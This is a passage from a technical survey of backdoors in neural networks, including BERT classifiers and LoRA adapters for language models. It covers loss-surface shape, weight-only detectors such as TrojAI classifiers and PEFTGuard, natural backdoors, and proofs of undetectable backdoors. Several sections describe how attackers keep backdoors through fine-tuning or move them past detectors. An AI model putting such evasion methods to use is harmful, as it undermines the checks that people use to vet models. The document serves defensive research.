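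The two-weight model also shows a case that FT-SAM can't repair. Clean loss doesn't depend on $v$, so neither the worst temporary change nor the training step that follows changes $v$. Even when FT-SAM lowers ASR, a flat clean loss doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is far away. Min and colleagues used a handful of poisoned images to restore it in models that FT-SAM had purified.

The same flattening technique can remove backdoors or protect them, depending on the data. FT-SAM removes them by flattening the loss on clean pictures alone. Pham and colleagues protected them by flattening a loss that also included triggered pictures with the attacker's label. Only this second loss trains the network to keep its trigger response at nearby weights.

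### Clean text pushed towards the target label

In *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a third surface. They measured how the probability a model gives the target label changes with its weights, using trigger-free texts from outside the target class. This surface differs from both clean loss and backdoor loss because it pairs clean inputs with the target label. The models were BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, and the triggers were features such as writing style or sentence structure rather than a fixed word.

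The idea is that trigger neurons are silent on clean text, but a small change in the weights can switch them on. The two-neuron network from the discussion of neuron order makes this concrete. If we add a bias of 1 to its trigger neuron, it computes

$$f(x,s) = 2\,\sigma(x) + 1.6\,\sigma(s+1) - 1.$$

A clean picture with $x=-1$ now scores 0.6, the same score it would get with the trigger. In a clean network, where the second neuron's outgoing weight is zero, the same change has no effect.

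In one comparison, Zeng and colleagues shifted the weights of a clean and a backdoored model along two random directions and averaged the results over 80 texts. The backdoored model's plot had three peaks where the target label became very probable, while the clean model's plot had none.

To test models for backdoors, Zeng and colleagues searched for a small change to one attention layer that would make a few clean texts receive the target label. They then checked whether the same change worked on other clean texts. In backdoored models it usually did, presumably because it had switched on a response that works for any text. They report an average F1 score above 0.95 for backdoors that work on inputs from any class, in an evaluation with 1,544 backdoored and 960 clean models. The F1 score accounts for both missed backdoors and false alarms.

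They also proved a version of the result for a two-layer network trained to its optimum on two classes of Gaussian data. The trigger shifts one part of the input in a direction perpendicular to the difference between the classes, by less than about 18% of the length of a class mean. If the classes are far enough apart and both models fit their data well, no weight change below a certain relative size makes the clean model assign most clean inputs to the target class, but some change of that size does so in the backdoored model. The theorem compares whole neighbourhoods of the two models, so it doesn't depend on $\lambda_{\max}$ at either.

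Zeng and colleagues also measured curvature in ten backdoored and ten clean models, after applying the weight changes their search had found. The backdoored models had much smaller Hessian eigenvalues, so the loss around them was flatter. These measurements describe the points the search reached, where clean text receives the attacker's label, so they don't show that the backdoored models were in flat minima before the search. They also don't conflict with the narrow basins in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, which concern triggered inputs at the original weights.

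### No characteristic shape

Karim and colleagues make the main case that backdoored solutions have a characteristic shape. They argue that backdoored networks converge to sharper minima than clean ones because they have to learn two kinds of data. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, $\lambda_{\max}$ was between 514 and 718. Their repair method, which penalises sharpness, reduced $\lambda_{\max}$ to below 3 and ASR to below 3% for the BadNets, Blended, Trojan and Dynamic attacks.

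It is unclear which loss these numbers describe. Karim and colleagues computed the Hessian on training samples, and their theorem uses the true labels of those samples. If the samples included triggered pictures, a backdoored network would get nearly all of those wrong, so it would not be at a minimum of that loss. The theorem gives a larger upper limit on curvature for the loss with poisoned samples than for the loss on clean ones. Each limit applies everywhere on its own loss surface, so the theorem can't show that a backdoored network is at a sharper point than a clean network on the same surface.

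Wu and colleagues measured the two losses separately, using 1,024 pictures for each Hessian and the same network design and data set. Most backdoored networks were at fairly flat points of the clean loss. The exception was WaNet, with a $\lambda_{\max}$ of 176.2. For triggered pictures, the shape depended on the attack:

| Attack | Trigger | Loss surface on triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LF, SIG, TrojanNN | Same for every picture | Flatter than on clean pictures |
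| BadNets | Same for every picture | Very sharp |
| SSBA, WaNet, Input-aware | Varies with the picture | Can be very sharp |

Wu and colleagues suggest that a flat loss surface helps explain why fixed triggers work so reliably on new images. BadNets doesn't fit that account, and they explain it instead with a path of unusually strong activations through the network.

Confidence could also produce some of these differences. For the logistic loss, the curvature with respect to a model's score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's label. That is 0.09 when $p$ is 90% and 0.001 when $p$ is 99.9%. A network that assigns this label a higher probability will tend to look flatter on triggered pictures, even if it predicts the same labels. Comparing attacks at equal backdoor loss would remove part of this effect.

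The two studies contradict each other most directly on the pruning method ANP. In Karim and colleagues' BadNets network, ANP reduced $\lambda_{\max}$ from 574 to 8, but Wu and colleagues found that it made the loss surface sharper on both clean and triggered pictures. They caution that sharpness on triggered pictures isn't meaningful after a repair, because the network is no longer at a minimum of the backdoor loss. That caveat doesn't apply to their clean measurement, which still conflicts with Karim and colleagues' result. Differences in the loss, weight scale or pruning settings could explain the disagreement.

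Removing a backdoor does not require a penalty on sharpness either. When Karim and colleagues left the penalty out of their repair method, the attack success rate still fell to between 2.7% and 6.4% for eight attacks, compared with 0.1% to 2.6% with the penalty. The penalty helped, but fine-tuning accounted for most of the reduction.

The measurements show that the shape of the minimum depends on the trigger, the loss and how the attacker trained the network. Pham and colleagues' experiments are the clearest evidence, because the same BadNets trigger in the same architecture produced both backdoors that vanished under fine-tuning and backdoors that survived it completely. An attacker can therefore avoid leaving a sharp minimum, though doing so may weaken the backdoor. When Karim and colleagues penalised sharpness while planting a BadNets backdoor, the strongest penalty cut its ASR from 100%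 to 76% and clean accuracy by only 1.3 points. Pham and colleagues' flat backdoors kept an ASR of 100%, so whether flattening weakens the backdoor seems to depend on how the attacker does it.

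## Can weights alone tell backdoored networks from clean ones?

Zeng and colleagues' detector has to run a suspect network on test sentences. A stricter test uses the weights alone. Researchers train many networks, some on clean data and some on poisoned data, then fit a classifier to predict from a network's weights which kind of data it was trained on. If backdoored networks filled a region of weight space with a simple boundary, the classifier would correctly label networks it was not trained on.

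The usual score is the ROC AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random backdoored network above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Zhang and colleagues ran the test on three attacks, each with 30 clean and 30 poisoned ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used raw weights as features and always tested on held-out networks.

| Attack | AUC | Precision | Recall | Linearity score |
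|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Blended | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| WaNet | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

Testing on left-out networks is essential because a flat boundary in a space of 11 million weights can separate almost any 60 points, however we label them.

The patch networks differ clearly from clean ones. The WaNet result could be luck, since with 60 networks an AUC of 0.62 is only about one and a half standard errors above guessing. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to linearity, but Blended has the highest linearity score and a much lower AUC than the patch. Each classifier had to recognise only one attack, so even a perfect score doesn't show that different backdoors lie in the same region.

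### A flat boundary through weight space

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether a hyperplane can separate backdoored networks from clean ones. They trained a logistic regression on the 1,000 weights whose AUC, when each weight was used alone as a detector, was furthest from 0.5. If all the networks started from the same pretrained network, they first subtracted the pretrained weights, which left the task vectors used in model merging.

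The method was entered in TrojAI, a series of detection competitions run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. In five of six rounds, covering pictures, text and game-playing agents, its AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00, but in the sixth it was 0.52.

The size of the weights explains little of this success. In one image-classification round, the average weight norms of clean and poisoned networks overlapped too much to be useful for detection, even though a network that reacts strongly to a small trigger might be expected to have larger weights. A more flexible classifier that used each layer's norm separately was right 64% of the time.

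### Coping with neuron order

Networks trained from different random weights have their neurons in different orders, which makes it hard to separate backdoored networks from clean ones with a flat boundary in weight space. If the boundary puts every reordered copy of a network on the same side, the average of those copies must be on that side too. In that average, all the weights between two fully connected hidden layers are equal, so most of the information about the network is lost.

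Huster and colleagues solve this by sorting the weights in each layer by value, which gives the same list for every neuron order. The table compares the AUC with and without sorting.

| Starting weights | Network | Data | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Small convolutional | MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Random | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Random | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
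| Random | Vision transformer | GTSRB | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Pretrained | MobileNet | CityScapes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Pretrained | ResNet | CityScapes | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Pretrained | Vision transformer | CityScapes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting usually helps when networks start from random weights and hurts when they share a pretrained start, because then a weight's position carries information. The CIFAR-100 networks are an exception, perhaps because the weights that distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones belong to the output labels, whose order never changes.

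Sorting also discards what the network computes. The two-neuron network from the discussion of neuron order, $2\sigma(x)+1.6\sigma(s)-1$, has incoming weights $0,0,1,1$ and outgoing weights $1.6,\,2$ after sorting. So does

$$2\,\sigma(x) + 1.6\,\sigma(x) - 1,$$

which classifies every picture correctly and ignores the trigger. No classifier could tell these two apart from the sorted lists. When sorting works on real networks, the classifier must be using side effects that poisoned training leaves in the distribution of weight values. That is evidence of a statistical difference between two populations, not of a boundary in weight space between networks that respond to a trigger and networks that don't.

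An alternative is a classifier designed to give the same output regardless of how the neurons are ordered. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes applying such permutation-symmetric networks to gradients, which gave an AUC of 0.76 on a difficult object-detection round. But computing gradients requires running the network, so this isn't a test of weights alone.

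### New triggers and new training recipes

Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, to test whether different triggers leave a common trace in the weights. The poisoned networks had learned either a checkerboard trigger or a faint watermark. The researchers fitted a classifier to networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other. Its AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting, and between 0.45 and 0.63 without. So these two backdoors leave a similar trace, at least when the data, architecture and training recipe stay the same.

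The linear classifier can fail when the test networks differ from the training networks. In the TrojAI round where its AUC was 0.52, the test networks came from a different distribution and had different triggers. None of the classifier's seven versions scored above 0.56, while another team reached 0.93 with a method that reconstructs the trigger.

Because each feature is a particular weight, every architecture needs its own classifier, usually trained on about 50 example networks. In a language round with only about 23 examples for each combination of task and architecture, many classifiers did poorly. With extra examples, all nine reached an AUC of at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77.

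On question answering, the hardest task in that round, detection worked less well for RoBERTa than for two less complex models. Huster and colleagues suggest that a backdoor is harder to detect in a network with spare capacity, because a network without it has to change more of its weights to fit the backdoor. Three architectures are weak evidence for this explanation, but it resembles Manoj and Blum's result that a backdoor needs spare memorization capacity.

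### Adapters for language models

Much recent work examines LoRA adapters, small add-ons that people share for adapting a language model. A developer leaves the model's weight matrix $W$ alone, trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, and uses $W+BA$. All adapters for one model share its neuron order, but an invertible matrix $R$ can still change the factors without changing the adapter:

$$(BR)(R^{-1}A) = BA.$$

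Classifiers avoid this ambiguity by using the product $BA$ or its singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along its main directions.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes each adapter by 20 numbers, five for each of four attention matrices in one layer. The five are the largest singular value, the overall norm, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy of the singular values, and how heavy-tailed the entries are. A logistic regression on these numbers correctly classified all 100 test adapters as backdoored or clean for each of Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

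The test adapters had the same two triggers and the same range of poisoning rates as the training adapters, so the result doesn't show that the classifier would detect a new attack. Each model also needed its own classifier. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that poisoning shifted adapters consistently within each model, but poisoned adapters from different models did not cluster together.

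The features that reveal a backdoor vary too. In this experiment, the overall norm was the weakest feature, with an average AUC between 0.57 and 0.61. But in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), simple norm statistics alone perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters in one group for a smaller Qwen model. Either pattern may depend on how the researchers trained their adapters.

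*PEFTGuard* (2024) offers a better test of unseen attacks. Its detector is a neural network that takes an adapter's full weight changes as input, and it was at least 98% accurate on attacks included in its training. When it was trained on only one of four text attacks and tested on the other three, its accuracy was between 50% and 64% in eleven of the twelve cases, where 50% is guessing. In the remaining case, the detector trained on unusual sentence structures recognised a biblical writing style 95% of the time.

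The AUC in those twelve cases was between 0.66 and 0.99, higher than one would expect from the accuracy. Backdoored adapters still tended to score above clean ones, but a threshold learned from one attack separated them poorly for another. This is consistent with different attacks shifting the weights in partly similar directions but by different amounts. Training on three attacks, using a loss that groups adapters of the same kind and averaging three classifiers, raised accuracy on the fourth attack to between 90% and 95%.

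When trained on LoRA adapters, *PEFTGuard* was 50% accurate on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the size of $A$ and $B$ during training. The AUC was 0.000, so every clean adapter received a higher backdoor score than every backdoored one. A classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters instead was 100% accurate. The two classes were therefore separable under both training methods, but the direction that indicated a backdoor in LoRA adapters indicated a clean adapter under AdaLoRA.

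All these results assume an attacker who isn't trying to hide. When an attacker trained a copy of PEFTGuard and adjusted the adapters' weights to evade it, one setting let 34% of backdoored adapters escape detection, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 94%. Another let 65% escape, with an ASR of 79%. Neither setting lowered clean accuracy. The backdoor was weaker when more adapters escaped, but an attacker can apparently move a backdoored adapter across the detector's learned boundary without destroying the attack.

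### Backdoors that nobody planted

These classifiers learn from labels that record whether someone poisoned a network's training, not whether some trigger works on the network. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, searched for triggers in 54 pretrained models from trusted sources and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model.

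In a standard VGG-16, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.8% of the ImageNet validation pictures to one class. For comparison, Tao and colleagues show a planted patch that covers 4.6%. In a text model that rates film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" could flip the rating of about 90% of the test reviews. Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data.

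Their definition of a backdoor deliberately leaves out how it got there. The network must be accurate, one trigger must change its answer on most of the intended inputs, and the trigger must not change how a person would classify them. By this definition, all 54 models were backdoored. If other trained networks are similar, almost all of the useful part of weight space is backdoored, and no clean region is left to separate from it.

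A narrower definition avoids this problem by fixing the trigger and target label. The networks with an ASR above, say, 90% then form a definite set, and the clean VGG-16 may lie outside it even though another patch fools it. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't test whether a network belongs to that set. Classifiers trained on a network's history are meant to avoid this difficulty by detecting traces of poisoning, but a network may show the same behaviour without those traces.

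### A region that no efficient test can recognise

A set can be well defined even when its members are hard to recognise. Suppose we toss a coin for each pair in a group of $n$ people to decide whether they are friends. We then either stop there or secretly choose $k$ of the people and make them all friends with one another. Anyone given the $k$ names can quickly check that they are all friends. Without the names, we could try every group of $k$ people if we had unlimited time. But computer scientists widely believe that when $k$ is well below $\sqrt n$, no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether someone planted such a group. An efficient algorithm here is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

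Similarly, a network has a backdoor if some trigger works on it. Someone who knows the trigger can confirm this in seconds, but finding an unknown trigger may require a search too large to finish.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that this is possible. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes two of their results. The first uses digital signatures and applies to a defender who can only query the network. The second holds even for a defender who can see every weight. It covers networks with a single layer of random weights, which are very different from the trained deep networks in this report, but the distribution that their clean weights should follow is known.

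Pretrained networks have no such known distribution. Choudhary and colleagues therefore define their own reference, a trained clean network with a little Gaussian noise added to some of its weights. Their theorem says that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell this reference from their backdoored version of the same network. It rests on the presumed difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse PCA, in which we receive $t$ samples and have to decide which of two distributions they came from:

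$$\mathcal N(0,\,I_d) \quad\text{or}\quad \mathcal N(0,\,I_d+\theta\,vv^{\top}).$$

Under the second distribution, the samples vary slightly more along a secret unit vector $v$. Only $k$ of its $d$ entries are nonzero, with $k$ at most about $\sqrt d$. The problem is assumed to be infeasible if $\theta$ grows more slowly than $k\sqrt{\log d/t}$. This assumption has support because an efficient solution would also give one for the friendship problem.

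If $f'$ is the noisy reference and $\tilde f$ the backdoored network, the theorem states that every efficient algorithm $G$ satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[G(\tilde f)=1]-\Pr[G(f')=1]\big| \to 0$$

as the modified layers become wider, provided their number is fixed and the hidden variance in each stays below the sparse PCA limit. $G$ may use all the weights, the data distribution and full knowledge of the attack method, but not the attacker's random choices, trigger or target. The proof shows that a detector that beat this limit would also solve sparse PCA. Logistic regression on weights is an efficient algorithm, so the theorem covers it too, even with many example networks to learn from.

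Two further assumptions ensure that the reference counts as clean. The original network must classify nearly all inputs by a clear margin, and the noise must change its scores by less than half that margin, so the predicted label stays the same. In nine combinations of architecture and data set, the original and the noisy reference gave the same label to at least 97.2% of images.

For a layer with 512 inputs, rounding $\sqrt{512}$ down gives $k = 22$, and there are more than $10^{38}$ ways to choose which 22 entries of $v$ are nonzero, too many to search exhaustively. The theorem describes only what happens as the width grows without limit, so it doesn't rule out a more efficient method at this size.

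The theorem compares a backdoored network with a clean one that has added noise, rather than with a normally trained one. If the noise were detectable, a model repository could reject every network that had it. Choudhary and colleagues would call this detector unsound because it also rejects clean networks, but a repository might accept this if few honest developers add such noise.

In the study's experiments, the average attack success rate was between 93.5% and 99.6% on CIFAR-10, and between 60.8% and 95.5% on SVHN and GTSRB. The study tested three detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, on ten backdoored networks and ten reference networks in each of the nine combinations. A detector's advantage is the absolute difference between the share of backdoored networks it flags and the share of reference networks it flags. The average advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for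 FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN. With so few networks, a detector that flagged 30% of them at random would have an average advantage of about 0.16, so these results are close to guessing. But all three detectors try to reconstruct a trigger, and the study didn't test a classifier trained on weights, such as Huster and colleagues'.

A defender could have identified some of these backdoored networks more simply, by measuring their accuracy on ordinary pictures. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy averaged 86.8% in the references and 78.3% in the backdoored networks. The references varied by only about 0.6 points, so this test would separate most of the two groups. The theorem allows the defender to measure accuracy, so those networks are evidently too small, or their backdoors too strong, for its limit to apply. The vision transformers are better examples because the backdoor barely changed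 their clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it was 97.3% with the backdoor and 97.5% without, at an ASR of 99.6%.

The theorem is compatible with the classifiers' success. Ordinary poisoning often leaves traces that a classifier can learn, but a backdoor can work without leaving any that an efficient algorithm could find. A weight classifier's failure is therefore not evidence that backdoored and clean networks are mixed together in weight space.

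An undetectable backdoor is not necessarily permanent. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the modified layers on clean images amounting to 1% of the training set. The attack success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on SVHN, but stayed above 99% for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10.
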